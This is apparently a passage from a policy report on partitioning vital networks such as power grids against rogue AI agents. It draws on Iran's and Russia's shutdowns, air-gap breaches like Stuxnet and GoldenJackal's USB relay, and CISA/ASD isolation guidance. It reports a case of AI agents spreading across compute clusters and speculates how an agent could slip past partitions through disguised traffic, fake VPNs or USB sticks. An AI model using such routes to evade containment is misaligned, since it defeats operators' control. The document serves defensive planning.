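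The last two failures are each reported in a single account, and Iran was under bombardment, so the shutdown may not have caused any of these failures. Eitaa's failure is the easiest to connect to the shutdown. When foreign apps disappear, their users move to domestic ones, which then need more storage and computing power than they have. A utility that moved its staff to a backup system during a partition could face the same shortage, unless it had tested the backup with everyone using it at once.

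Official media blamed the bank failures on hardware changes. Another Iranian outlet, Tabnak, passed on a report that Bank Melli had shut down its own servers to avoid a cyberattack like one that had reportedly hit Bank Sepah. Filterwatch also heard that TIC had told network administrators to back up their data immediately. If the Tabnak report is right, at least one large bank did not trust the isolation of the national network to protect it, and disconnected from that network as well.

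The government found the total cut hard to sustain and kept adding exceptions. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, found that the traffic still reaching the country was higher from the start than in January, because more exemptions were in place, and that it then grew steadily. By mid-April mobile operators were openly selling "Internet Pro", unfiltered access for a limited group of customers. Madory notes that this undercut the official argument that the shutdown was a defence against cyberattacks. A critic in Tehran made a similar point, noting that military officials and diplomats kept full access even though they seemed the most likely targets.

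DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) reported that access began to return on 26 May, though many older blocks remained, and that by official figures the shutdown had cost about $37.7 million a day. On the first day, nearly 92 per cent of the web requests that Cloudflare (2026) received from Iran came from Tehran. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that the number of devices able to connect that week was 86 per cent of normal, while the amount of data they moved was 40 per cent of normal. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that traffic later climbed as high as 90 per cent and then settled at about 59 per cent, almost exactly where it had been in February.

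The banks continued to have trouble after the country reconnected. Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026) reports that cyberattacks in June disrupted card services at three banks, including Bank Melli, which suspended all card operations to prevent further unauthorised access. Nobody has said publicly whether the attackers got in after the reconnection or already had access before it.

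Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* reported that by September the government had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions. By then, Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, was calling the blocking a failure, as heise online's *Irans Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* (2026) also reported.

### Russia's law and its drills

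Russia is harder to cut off at the border than Iran, because many Russian companies have their own links abroad. Its "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, deals with this by requiring each operator to install filtering devices inside its network that Roskomnadzor, the telecoms regulator, controls remotely. The law also provides for a national version of DNS, lets Roskomnadzor take over the routing of traffic when it sees a threat, and requires operators to take part in drills.

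Russia's traffic-blocking devices, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, were widespread by 2022. In *TSPU* (2022), Xue and colleagues found more than a million internet addresses behind them, in 650 autonomous systems. About 70 per cent of those addresses were within two network hops of a device. Because the devices are so close to users, they can block traffic between two Russian cities or within one, which a gateway at the border can't do.

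It can also block the wrong traffic across the country at once. When Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter in March 2021, its devices looked for "t.co", the domain Twitter uses for shortened links. They also slowed down every other site with those characters in its name, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. A utility that installed remotely controlled filters at 200 substations could make a similar mistake at all of them in seconds, and an intruder who took over the controls could cause the same disruption on purpose.

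Russia has rehearsed disconnection several times, but most of what is known about the results comes from the officials who ran the tests. After a drill in December 2019, the communications ministry declared the authorities and operators ready to respond to threats, and ordinary users had noticed nothing. In the summer of 2021, the newspaper RBC reported that all the big operators had taken part in a month of tests, which included physically disconnecting the Russian part of the internet. RBC's source called the tests successful, but it remained unclear how long the disconnection lasted or how much of the network it covered.

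If nobody notices a drill, it could be because Russia can manage without the outside world or because the operators disconnected very little. Without published measurements, there is no way to tell which.

During a test on the night of 4–5 July 2023, Russian users lost access to foreign sites such as Google and Wikipedia. Russian Railways and the agricultural inspection agency had problems with their online services at around the same time, but both blamed cyberattacks. If the test caused these problems, it exposed a dependency that the operators had missed. The uncertainty matters because an organisation that rehearses a partition needs to know which failures the rehearsal caused.

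In December 2024 Roskomnadzor tried something closer to a real partition in the North Caucasus regions of Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia. For up to a day, residents reportedly could not reach YouTube, Google, WhatsApp or Telegram, and most VPNs did not help. They also lost some services of Yandex, Russia's own search company. Roskomnadzor had said beforehand that such exercises would test whether Russia's internet could keep working under deliberate interference from abroad. The loss of Yandex services suggests that even a leading domestic company relied on something outside the boundary, although the filters may have blocked too much.

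### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Since May 2025, Russia has shut down mobile internet far more often than it has practiced disconnecting from the global internet. The stated reason is that Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate and send back data. Na Svyazi, a Russian group that tracks outages, counted 69 shutdowns in May 2025 and more than 2,000 in July. Most fixed lines kept working, as they had in Iran in 2022. But many shops' card terminals and some ATMs use the mobile network, and taxi drivers and couriers need it to find customers.

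The digital ministry responded with an allowlist of services that would keep working while the rest of the mobile internet was off. The first version, in September 2025, included government services, Yandex, the social network VK, the state-backed messenger Max, large online shops and the website of the Mir card system. Banks were added later. To qualify, a service had to run on computers inside Russia, which makes sense for services meant to keep working when connections across the border are cut. In March 2026, long mobile outages also reached central Moscow.

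Russia took several months to move from shutdowns to an allowlist, with thousands of local outages to learn from, and officials were still adding to the list after that. Essential services are evidently hard to list in advance, even for a government that has been planning for isolation since 2019. A power company would have fewer services to list, but it would have to get the list right the first time.

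Russia also worried about drones carrying SIM cards across its border. In October 2025 it began blocking mobile data for 24 hours on foreign SIM cards that had just entered the country. In November it extended the delay to Russian SIM cards returning from abroad, though their owners could end it early by passing a check that they were human. The delay gives defenders time to react to a new device, but the check would be a poor defence against an AI agent, which could probably pass it or pay someone to do so.

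### Ten months in Xinjiang

On 5 July 2009, ethnic riots broke out in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and nearly 200 people died by the official count. The authorities said the organisers had used the internet and text messages, and cut off both across the region, along with international phone calls. For months, the region's more than 20 million people could open few websites except those hosted inside Xinjiang, such as the sites of the regional government and local banks.

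The websites of the state news agency Xinhua and the newspaper *People's Daily* were the first outside sites to come back, at the end of December. Parts of two commercial portals followed in January. Text messages also returned that month, with a limit of 20 a day. Full access, by Chinese standards, resumed on 14 May 2010.

Xinjiang's shutdown was the longest of these and in some ways the most encouraging. A region with more people than many countries went without the wider internet for ten months, and its basic services did not collapse. But the shutdown began in 2009, when far fewer shops, clinics and utilities depended on software running in distant data centres. Xinjiang also remained part of China's power, banking and telephone systems, and could bring in engineers and spare parts from neighbouring provinces. The authorities cut off the public's access, but organisations with private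 lines to the rest of China could presumably keep using them.

Business people who needed the internet took trains from Xinjiang to towns in neighbouring Gansu province and worked from internet cafés there. Foreign journalists could get online at a hotel in Ürümqi, where officials had set up a press centre.

### How people got through

Some people in Iran got online from home through Starlink, a satellite internet service that has accepted connections from the country since the 2022 protests without a government licence. Activists smuggled in terminals, and in January 2026 people shared them with friends and neighbours. Prakash counts Starlink among the tools that the shutdown disabled, whereas Filterwatch reports that the terminals connected thousands of people. Both can be true, since the government jammed the signal only in some urban areas. People kept using Starlink despite a law that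 treats its use as espionage, punishable by death. A power company could search for satellite dishes much more easily than a government can, because it would only have to search its own buildings.

The shutdown also leaked through exempted users, who shared their approved connections or sold access to them. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes the government's attempts to stop this in March. On 13 March the government cut off white SIM cards that it had given to the oil ministry for essential transactions. Two days later the remaining traffic on the largest mobile network fell almost to nothing. The government had no quick way to separate approved users from the people using their connections, so it ended the exemption and accepted the damage to its own ministry.

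An AI agent could also hide among approved traffic. To help Iranians reach the outside world, Filterwatch recommends that supporters abroad set up servers inside Iran that relay messages disguised as permitted data. An agent with a few compromised machines inside a partition could do the same.

Some apparent leaks were Iranian companies' systems whose traffic did not pass through TIC's gateway. During the deepest part of the second shutdown, about 1,000 machines belonging to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, could still be reached from abroad. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that almost all the routes to them led to sites outside Iran and never passed through the gateway. SabaIdea, which runs a popular Iranian video site, had 15 blocks of addresses. Five went through a British delivery network and stayed up, while the rest went through TIC and lost their connections. An inventory based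 on who owns a system, or where a database says it is, will therefore put some systems on the wrong side of the boundary, possibly including cloud software that a utility owns but that runs outside the partition.

Other machines that stayed reachable really were in Iran, including parts of the largest mobile operator's core network, the state's backbone and 186 machines in TIC's gateway network. They answered scans from abroad on at least 12 of the 14 days when connectivity was lowest. An answer to a scan doesn't mean that anyone could have broken in. But TIC was enforcing the cut, and some of its own machines were among the few in Iran that an outsider could still contact. Those would be the first machines to hide in a partition against AI agents.

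The shutdowns also drove people to take risks with software. When ordinary VPNs stopped working, Iranians shared connection settings for other tools on Telegram and in the comments on state-approved news sites. Nobody could be sure who had made them or whether they were safe. Aref argued in September that the mass use of such tools had weakened the state's control over its own security, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. He had political reasons to say so, but the danger is real, because each tool ran on a phone or computer that was also connected to the domestic network. An AI agent could offer a free VPN to people on an isolated network as a way to get into it.

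## Networks kept apart permanently, and how they leak

Some military, industrial and government networks are permanently separated from the internet, whereas Iran had to close a boundary that had been open the day before. Nobody has to cut these networks off in a crisis, and their staff already know how to work without a connection, so in principle they pass the first two tests before the crisis starts. But keeping a separate network clean and its boundary closed for years has proved hard.

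### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known breach of an air gap. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but engineers used laptops to program its controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and were allowed to bring their equipment inside. The earliest known version probably travelled on an engineer's laptop or in an infected configuration file on a USB stick. A later version, from 2009, could also copy itself across local networks.

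*Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that the Stuxnet infections began at five Iranian organisations with close links to the nuclear programme. Stuxnet logged the machines it passed through, which let Symantec researchers conclude that every infection had started outside the Natanz plant. The worm spread from one of the five organisations to many computers in Iran and abroad, which led to its discovery in 2010.

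Stuxnet was designed to reprogram controllers and hide the changes from the operators, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). One attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop so that operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. Another attack sped up the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

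In August 2010 Iran's national telecoms provider blocked the servers the attackers had been using to monitor and modify the campaign. By then the block had little effect, because Stuxnet could run without the servers, and Langner points out that even its makers had no way to call it off. Operators who disconnected with such a program already in their controllers would need a way to check the equipment that bypasses those controllers, such as reading a gauge in person.

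### USB sticks as a slow connection

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. They were tools for spying, though at least one could also be used for sabotage. Researchers have shown in laboratories that malware can send data out of an isolated computer as sound, light, heat or radio waves, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker doing so.

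A spying group called GoldenJackal has since turned out to have built two such toolsets within five years, which ESET considers unusual. It used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and the other against a government body in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. The first worked roughly like this:

1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB stick that someone plugged in, probably disguised as a folder.
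2. Someone carried the stick to an isolated computer and opened the folder. The malware installed itself and saved a description of the computer to the stick.
3. When the stick returned to the connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers' server, which replied with programs to run.
4. On the stick's next trip, the isolated computer ran those programs automatically.

(The first step is partly inference, because ESET never found the component that did the copying.)

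The attackers therefore had to wait for an employee to cross the gap three times before they could run a program of their choice. About half of the 17 earlier toolsets had no way to receive instructions and could only carry out fixed tasks. An AI agent would not have to wait, because it could work out what to do once it was inside. The compressed 14-gigabyte model from the earlier calculation would fit on an ordinary USB stick and could cross in one trip, though it would need a computer on the other side that could run it.

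ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible and cleaning every drive before it is plugged in. But an isolated network still needs software updates and new configuration files, so a few ports usually have to stay. One careless connection can take a long time to undo. Slides from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev describe a worm that got into a laptop on the US Central Command's network and spread from there to classified networks. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

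### Industrial equipment that turns out to be online

Some industrial devices have no air gap, so attackers can reach them from the public internet without a USB stick. Several groups count these devices, and their totals differ widely.

Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched the database of Shodan, a company that scans the internet, for devices using 15 industrial protocols. Shodan cannot search for many of these protocols directly, so they looked for typical ports and identifying text, which misses devices with unusual settings. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, used scans of every port and counted an address only if it completed an exchange in one of 17 industrial protocols. Censys, in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), gives an average from its own scans. Umbelino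 (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, counts the different addresses that appear each month, so a device that changes its address within the month may count twice.

| Count | Period | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | 68,243 | Devices in Shodan's database |
| Censys | Early 2026 | About 134,000 | Hosts (machines with an internet address) |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024–25 | About 150,000 | Addresses, including decoys |
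| Umbelino | 2025 | About 180,000 | Addresses per month |

Some of these devices are decoys that security researchers set up to imitate industrial equipment so they can study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that decoys made up 15 per cent of the addresses in their data in April 2024 and 25 per cent in January 2025. Removing them would leave roughly 110,000 to 130,000 real devices.

Even a count of one manufacturer's equipment in one country is uncertain. After attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, published counts of reachable Rockwell controllers in the United States ranged from about 1,600 to 2,900. Cheek (2026) investigated why in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. Over a third of the hosts in one worldwide count were mobile modems with a controller behind them. Many hosts had neighbouring addresses and looked identical, so 434 of them probably belonged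 to only about 285 installations. A search at one point in time found 1,512 controllers, but a month of searching found 2,810, because their connections were intermittent. A utility that scans its own network only once may therefore miss an exposed controller.

These totals mean that tens of thousands of industrial systems have no gap between them and the internet, though many of the devices run heating in offices or machines in small factories. The totals don't show how many owners believed their equipment was isolated. Censys found about 4 per cent more exposed systems in early 2026 than in 2024. About 70 per cent were on consumer and mobile networks, where the address often identifies only the telephone company, so someone who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to warn its owner.

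The July attacks are better evidence of supposedly isolated networks that were still connected. CISA (2026) warned that attackers were reaching controllers through mobile modems, among other routes, and that operators, vendors or contractors had installed some of the modems without documenting them. It told even utilities with mature security to check their outside connections. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacks hit more than 100 exposed systems, many of which had no firewall between the modem and the internet. A water company that had disconnected its office network from its control network would still have been exposed through such a modem.

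The attackers used a crude method, changing the controllers' passwords and addresses so that operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported loss of pressure and flooding, with victims in at least seven states. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. At least one utility also found altered control programs at several sites, so it could not assume that equipment was free of tampering once disconnected. Officials had no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

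The agencies also noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. A contractor who reuses an insecure setup can leave the same weakness at dozens of utilities.

### Singapore takes the web off office computers

Three Asian governments have tried separation on a much larger scale, in ordinary offices. In 2016 Singapore announced that it would remove web access from about 100,000 public servants' computers by the following May. Staff could still use email on those machines, but they had to browse the web on their own phones or on separate government computers. This made it harder for malware on an office computer to contact its controllers, but it was well short of an air gap, since a malicious attachment could still arrive by email.

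Public hospitals had not adopted the policy when intruders broke into SingHealth, the country's largest health group. The official inquiry found that the intruders had access to a workstation by August 2017. Between late June and early July 2018 they copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister. Teo Chee Hean, then a deputy prime minister, said separation could and should have been in place and would have disrupted the attack. That is plausible, because the intruders needed an internet connection to control their malware and take the data out.

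Within days, the health ministry cut web access for staff throughout the public hospitals, a kind of emergency partition. Care continued, but with delays, because clinics relied on websites for routine work. The ministry soon began testing a compromise in which a remote server opened web pages and sent staff only pictures of them.

Separation did not stop data from leaving by other routes. In early 2019 a contractor put a database of more than 800,000 blood donors on an internet-accessible server, where it stayed for over two months. Perfectly sealing the government's own network would not have prevented the exposure.

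Singapore has also reopened parts of the boundary on purpose. In 2018 it began moving its less sensitive systems to commercial cloud services, which its engineers could not use properly from machines without internet access. In 2023 it introduced Pair, a writing and research assistant for public servants that runs on commercial AI models.

### South Korea's two computers per desk

From the late 2000s, South Korea's central government offices gave many staff two computers, one for internal work and one for the internet. After an attack in March 2013 wiped tens of thousands of machines at banks and broadcasters, financial regulators ordered banks to separate their networks too. Banks had to physically separate their data centres, but head offices and branches could use software to keep internal work and internet use apart on one machine.

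In 2016 intruders got from the internet into the South Korean military's internal network, which was supposed to be separate. Investigators found that a contractor had left the two networks connected at a defence data centre. The intruders spread malware through the server that distributed antivirus updates, infecting about 3,200 computers, including about 700 on the internal network. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament, said in 2017 that the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including war plans. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied it.

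The update server made this single forgotten link much more dangerous. An isolated network needs a trusted machine to send updates to all its other machines, and an intruder who takes over that machine can reach all of them.

Remote working created another way into the separated networks. In 2025 the National Intelligence Service confirmed that, for almost three years, intruders had used stolen digital certificates to get into the government's internal document system through its remote-access system. The separation rules were in force throughout, but the certificates made the intruders look like officials working from home.

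Banks and software firms had long complained that the rules kept developers from using cloud services and common online tools. Regulators let financial staff work remotely during the pandemic in 2020. Most AI services also run in outside data centres that a separated network can't reach. Regulators therefore announced a gradual relaxation in August 2024 that would let banks apply to use generative AI. The intelligence service has developed a framework that sorts government systems into classified, sensitive and open, and lets the less sensitive ones connect more freely.

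### Japan divides its town halls

In 2015 staff at the Japan Pension Service opened malicious emails, and intruders took the details of about 1.25 million people. The core pension database was not connected to the internet, but employees had copied records from it to a shared drive on the office network, which was online.

The government then had every municipality divide its systems into three networks. One held residents' tax and identity records, another handled internal work and connected to a closed government network, and the third had internet access. Each prefecture also gathered its municipalities' internet connections into a shared, monitored gateway, which reduced the number of boundary points. Files from the internet had to pass through software that removed anything executable before staff could open them at work.

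The ministry in charge reported a large drop in security incidents. This is some of the best evidence for separation, but the shared gateways and other new controls arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to separation.

Staff found the system slow and awkward, and it got in the way of cloud services and working from home. In 2020 the ministry let municipalities move ordinary office work to the internet-connected side if they added other protections. In 2024 it also approved direct connections from the internal network to selected cloud services. Staff in the city of Yokosuka had already begun sending questions to ChatGPT in 2023, through a chat program on the closed government network.

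People also carried data out. In 2022 a worker for a contractor to the city of Amagasaki copied the records of all the city's roughly 460,000 residents to USB sticks and left with them in a bag, without anyone at the city stopping him. He lost the bag after going out drinking and found it two days later. The data was encrypted, and there was no sign that anyone had read it.

All three countries kept their most sensitive systems apart and loosened the rules for everyday work. That may be a sensible trade against ordinary criminals, but it creates problems against rogue AI. Staff now depend on outside AI services that a partition would cut off, and before any partition, text written by those services flows into networks whose owners worked hard to close them. A government that wants to keep the option of isolation would have to ensure that none of its vital systems needs the new connections.

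### Private paths for Swiss banks

The Secure Swiss Finance Network falls between an air gap and an ordinary internet connection. Switzerland's central bank and SIX, the company that runs the country's interbank payment system, launched it in 2021. Approved banks use it to exchange payments through several competing telecoms carriers, without relying on the public internet's routing.

The network uses SCION, a routing system from the university ETH Zurich. Under BGP, the sender has no say in a packet's route. Under SCION, the sender chooses from a list of approved paths:

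1. Certain networks at the centre of the group regularly send out messages to discover paths. Each network that passes one on adds its own links and a short code, computed with a secret key.
2. Directory servers within the group store the resulting pieces of path.
3. A bank's gateway fetches the pieces it needs, joins them into a complete path and writes that path into each packet.
4. Every network along the way checks its own code and forwards the packet only if the code is valid.

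A network outside the group can't attract the banks' traffic by announcing a false route, because no router on the path acts on such announcements. If a link fails, the gateway can switch to another path it already has.

The group, which SCION calls an isolation domain, also decides whom to trust. Its members agree on a signed file that lists the group's root keys and central networks, and a set number of members must vote for any change to it. The registries that could revoke a network's BGPsec certificate have no such power here, so an authority abroad could not shut out a Swiss bank by withdrawing a key. Members' certificates typically expire within days, so the group has to keep its certificate service running during a crisis or its members will gradually lose their connections.

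SCION is only partly independent of the internet's equipment. Carriers link their SCION routers directly to one another, so the finance network should survive a worldwide failure of BGP. But within each carrier, SCION traffic generally crosses the same fibres, buildings and switches as everything else, so the network is not physically separate in the terms used here. If a Swiss carrier's core network collapsed as Rogers's did, its SCION service would probably go down too, and the banks would need their second carrier. An AI agent that controlled a carrier's equipment could drop the packets, but it could not redirect them along a path that the group had not approved.

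SCION protects the paths between members, but each member must secure its own systems. The banks still have ordinary internet access, and an agent that took over a computer with access to both networks could use the bank's approved identity. SCION could still be useful to power companies that must exchange data over rented lines while cut off from the internet, as long as they set it up beforehand.

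### Why nobody knows how often air gaps leak

Breaches of air gaps become public because they are rare or remarkable, and many probably never come to light. ESET learns about new malware mainly from its software on customers' computers, which reports back over the internet, and isolated computers can't do that. It knows of three of the 17 toolsets only from leaked documents. Someone uploaded an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-checking service in 2007, and antivirus companies took six years to identify it. *USBCulprit* (Guri, 2021) calls malware that jumps air gaps a rare finding, which reflects how hard it is to find as much as how often it occurs.

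Calculating a leak rate would also require the number of air-gapped networks, which nobody has counted. Ten public breaches over ten years, for example, would be consistent with very different rates. If there were 1,000 such networks and every breach became public, the rate would be 0.1 per cent per network per year. If only one breach in 20 became public, it would be 2 per cent, or 20 per cent if there were also only 100 networks.

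The bias can also make separation look worse than it is, because nobody has a reason to write about a network that stays sealed for 20 years. A regulator could estimate how often separation fails by inspecting a random sample of supposedly isolated networks, including those with no apparent problems, and publishing how many had an open link or an intruder.

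## Official plans and exercises for running vital systems cut off

Few utilities will accept permanent separation, because they use their outside connections every day. Several governments now want them to stay connected in normal times and be ready to disconnect in a crisis. The Australian Signals Directorate began the most developed plan for this, CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure), and the United States then took it up. It is the closest existing plan to one for splitting vital systems off from a compromised internet, although the agencies had human attackers in mind.

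### From an Australian plan to a joint one

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first version of its guidance for operators on 13 October 2025. It said they should be able to run their vital systems for three months while disconnected from all other networks, and rebuild those systems completely if an intruder had got in. The directorate named five hacking groups that it linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and also warned about criminals.

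CISA announced an American version on 5 May 2026. It told operators to prepare for a conflict in which they could not rely on their telephone companies, internet providers or suppliers, and attackers were targeting their control networks. A month earlier, according to Crowell & Moring, six federal agencies had confirmed that Iranian hackers were exploiting internet-connected control equipment and had disrupted some operations.

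On 28 July 2026 the two agencies published joint guidance with the FBI and other partners. CISA (2026) presented it as practical help for operators who need to isolate their equipment during a serious incident. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the guidance draws on a three-year programme in which the Australian agency examined many operators' control networks from the inside.

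The joint guidance came out two weeks after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, but it deals only with hostile states and criminals. When officials mention AI in connection with it, they mean a tool that people use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the things making malicious actors more capable. In the United States, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* reports CISA's view that attacks by AI agents differ in speed and scale but use the same tactics. Geller (2026) observed in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly.

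If CISA is right about tactics, most of the plan also applies to rogue AI. An unplugged cable blocks an AI agent with a stolen password just as it blocks a human spy. Operators would still need a list of connections, separate equipment and offline backups, and they would still have reason to assume that an intruder is already inside.

The assumptions about timing fit an AI contingency less well. The agencies expect the threat to worsen gradually, so that an operator can close one pathway after another. They also write about periods of crisis, which eventually end. A war can end with a ceasefire, but nobody could speak for scattered copies of an AI and announce that they had stopped.

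### Why three months

The three-month target is meant to make companies plan for more than a short inconvenience. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the Australian agency, told iTnews that a company might manage a week or two without its billing system, but three months would hurt. A company that has prepared for three months also has time to work out what to do if the crisis lasts six.

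The number comes from Australia. CISA asks for "weeks to months", and the phrase in the joint guidance is "an extended period". The difference affects how much fuel and how many spare parts and extra staff an operator decides to pay for.

Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 88 days, almost exactly as long as the Australian target, and some Iranian banks and messaging apps were failing within about two weeks. Iran was being bombed and was trying to run online services for a whole country, which is far harder than supplying power to selected customers. Even so, a network that works for the first few days could still fail in the third week.

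If the threat is rogue AI, three months is a guess at how long the outside world would take to become safe again. That might be plenty if the agents were confined to a few companies' data centres. After the lockout at Hugging Face, OpenAI took less than three weeks to find and shut down the last version of the model involved, on its own machines. Three months would be too short if copies were lying dormant on other people's computers, and the operator would then have to reconnect to a dangerous network or keep running without it.

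### The six steps

The agencies set out six steps for building the ability to isolate:

1. Identify the vital systems and networks.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and set a target for how much power or water they must receive.
3. Sort machines and networks by how critical they are and how exposed to attack, so that similar ones can share a zone.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and mark where it could be cut.
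5. Build physical separation and the points at which staff can disconnect.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

CISA's version starts with the customers, which seems the better order because an electricity company can't tell which substations are vital until it knows which hospitals and military bases it has to supply.

In the fourth step, engineers record who owns each connection, what information crosses it and how long the company could do without it. They also write down emergency contact details for the organisation at the other end, because a grid operator that stops receiving a neighbour's readings will want to telephone someone, and the number may be stored on a system that has gone offline.

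The fifth step costs the most, because the control network needs its own version of every service it shared with the office. The Australian Signals Directorate's web edition (2026) extends this to backup power, cooling and building security, which it says operators should manage only from their most critical networks. An agent that could switch off a control room's cooling could disrupt the control system without entering it.

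Operators also have to decide which systems are vital, and Hutchison expects them to find that hard. Some systems that the control equipment depends on are in the office network, while managers may consider some systems vital that don't affect whether water flows. Her agency is writing separate advice for executives and boards on how to identify the vital ones.

### A fictional electricity company disconnects

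The agencies illustrate the plan with a fictional electricity transmission company. Its control centre runs the software that monitors and operates the grid, and the control and safety systems at its substations sit behind that software. The company disconnects in five stages, each with a trigger it has defined in advance.

1. Remote workers lose access. They normally reach the control network through a jump host, an intermediate computer on the office side, so one change shuts out engineers at home and anyone who has stolen their passwords.
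2. Staff in the company's own buildings lose remote access too. An engineer who wants to change a setting now has to go to a machine inside the control network.
3. The company cuts every link between its control network and other systems, including office ones. An agent that has taken over the office network can no longer use it to reach the grid, and automatic processes that crossed the boundary become manual.
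4. It cuts lower-priority links to other utilities' control networks. The most important ones stay up for now.
5. It cuts everything that remains, including the links to other grids and to the independent organisation that coordinates them.

The steps run from the least to the most disruptive, as far as the likely effects can be judged. A company could tolerate the nuisance of losing remote access on a false alarm, but losing live data from neighbouring grids makes the electricity system itself harder to run. Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience".

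That order suits a slow intruder such as Volt Typhoon better than a fast one. If managers took three hours to approve each of the five stages, isolating the company would take 15 hours. The agents at Hugging Face went from one machine to high-level control of several clusters in under 13 hours. A plan for AI would need a trigger that takes the company straight to the fifth stage, and night-shift staff with permission to use it.

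The fourth stage also assumes that neighbouring utilities are safer than the company's own office, which makes sense if a state has attacked one company. But if agents are spreading everywhere, they may come in through a neighbour's control network, which the company has no way to inspect.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may miss dependencies. For example, two substations might each pass when isolated alone because each can get its time signal from the other, then fail when isolated together. Staff should also keep a paper copy of the plan, which they can read when the network is down and which an agent in the office system can't search for the isolation triggers.

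### Checking that the cut has worked

After the company disconnects, its engineers have to confirm that no path remains and keep checking for as long as the isolation lasts. The agencies recommend two kinds of check.

Engineers first read the routing tables on both sides of the boundary. This is easier if the company has given each network its own range of addresses. If every address in the control network begins with 10.20 and every office address with 10.30, engineers can easily spot a route to a 10.30 address on a control-room router. Routers can also log each change to their tables and raise an alarm when a forbidden route appears.

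In the second check, equipment monitors traffic inside the network and regularly tries to connect between the control side and the office in both directions. If any attempt succeeds, someone has removed the barrier or it never worked.

Either check could miss the kind of modem that attackers used against American water utilities in July. If a contractor has plugged a mobile modem into one controller, the company's routers may have no route to it, in which case a test from the office won't go through it. Engineers would have to notice odd traffic from the controller or find the modem by walking around the site. A test also proves little if an intruder controls the equipment that runs it. The gateway in Iran, for example, answered for machines that did not exist.

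The agencies therefore recommend out-of-band management for routers and firewalls, from computers used for nothing else.

### Letting data out but not in

Complete isolation stops outsiders from seeing the company's data, and the operators of neighbouring grids need to see its power flows. A data diode is a device that can solve this by letting information out without giving anyone a way in.

In a typical design, a light source on the control side sends signals through an optical fibre to a light sensor on the outside. The control side has no sensor and the outside has no light source, so no signal can travel back along the fibre. The hardware enforces this restriction, whereas a firewall relies on software rules that an intruder who takes it over can change.

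One-way traffic is difficult to set up because most network software expects replies. A computer usually exchanges handshake messages with the receiver before sending a file, and resends anything that goes missing. With a diode in between, software on the inside has to imitate the missing replies, and the sender can't find out whether the data arrived, so it can only send everything several times. If one message in 1,000 is lost at random, sending each three times reduces the loss to one in a billion, though a fault that lasts a minute could destroy all three copies. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can drop handshake messages and disrupt operations, and tells operators to get expert help.

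A network with a diode doesn't meet the strict definition of a partition, since traffic still leaves it. An agent inside could send stolen data out, but it could not receive instructions that way, and agents outside could not reach the equipment, which is the protection a grid needs most. The barrier would hold no matter how clever the agent was, for the reason the two RAND researchers gave in their work on physical limits.

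A diode doesn't help with data that has to come in, such as a software update or an order from the grid coordinator to reduce output. Staff could take the order by telephone. If the company installed a second diode pointing inwards, it would recreate a two-way connection and have to trust whatever software checked the incoming data.

### Sites too far apart to isolate

The agencies concede that a company with widely scattered sites may not be able to physically isolate every one completely. A water treatment works can keep its controls, pumps and staff on one site, but a transmission company's control centre may need to exchange data with a substation 300 kilometres away. If both disconnect from everything, they also lose their link to each other.

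A company that owns its fibre can reserve part of it for control traffic, but one that rents lines has to rely on encryption. A dedicated device at each end creates an encrypted tunnel across the carrier's network and should reject every packet that isn't part of the tunnel. Staff should be able to change the devices' settings only from inside the control network. The agencies rule out using the encryption built into control equipment, and they warn that a carrier's "private" service may separate customers only by labels on their traffic.

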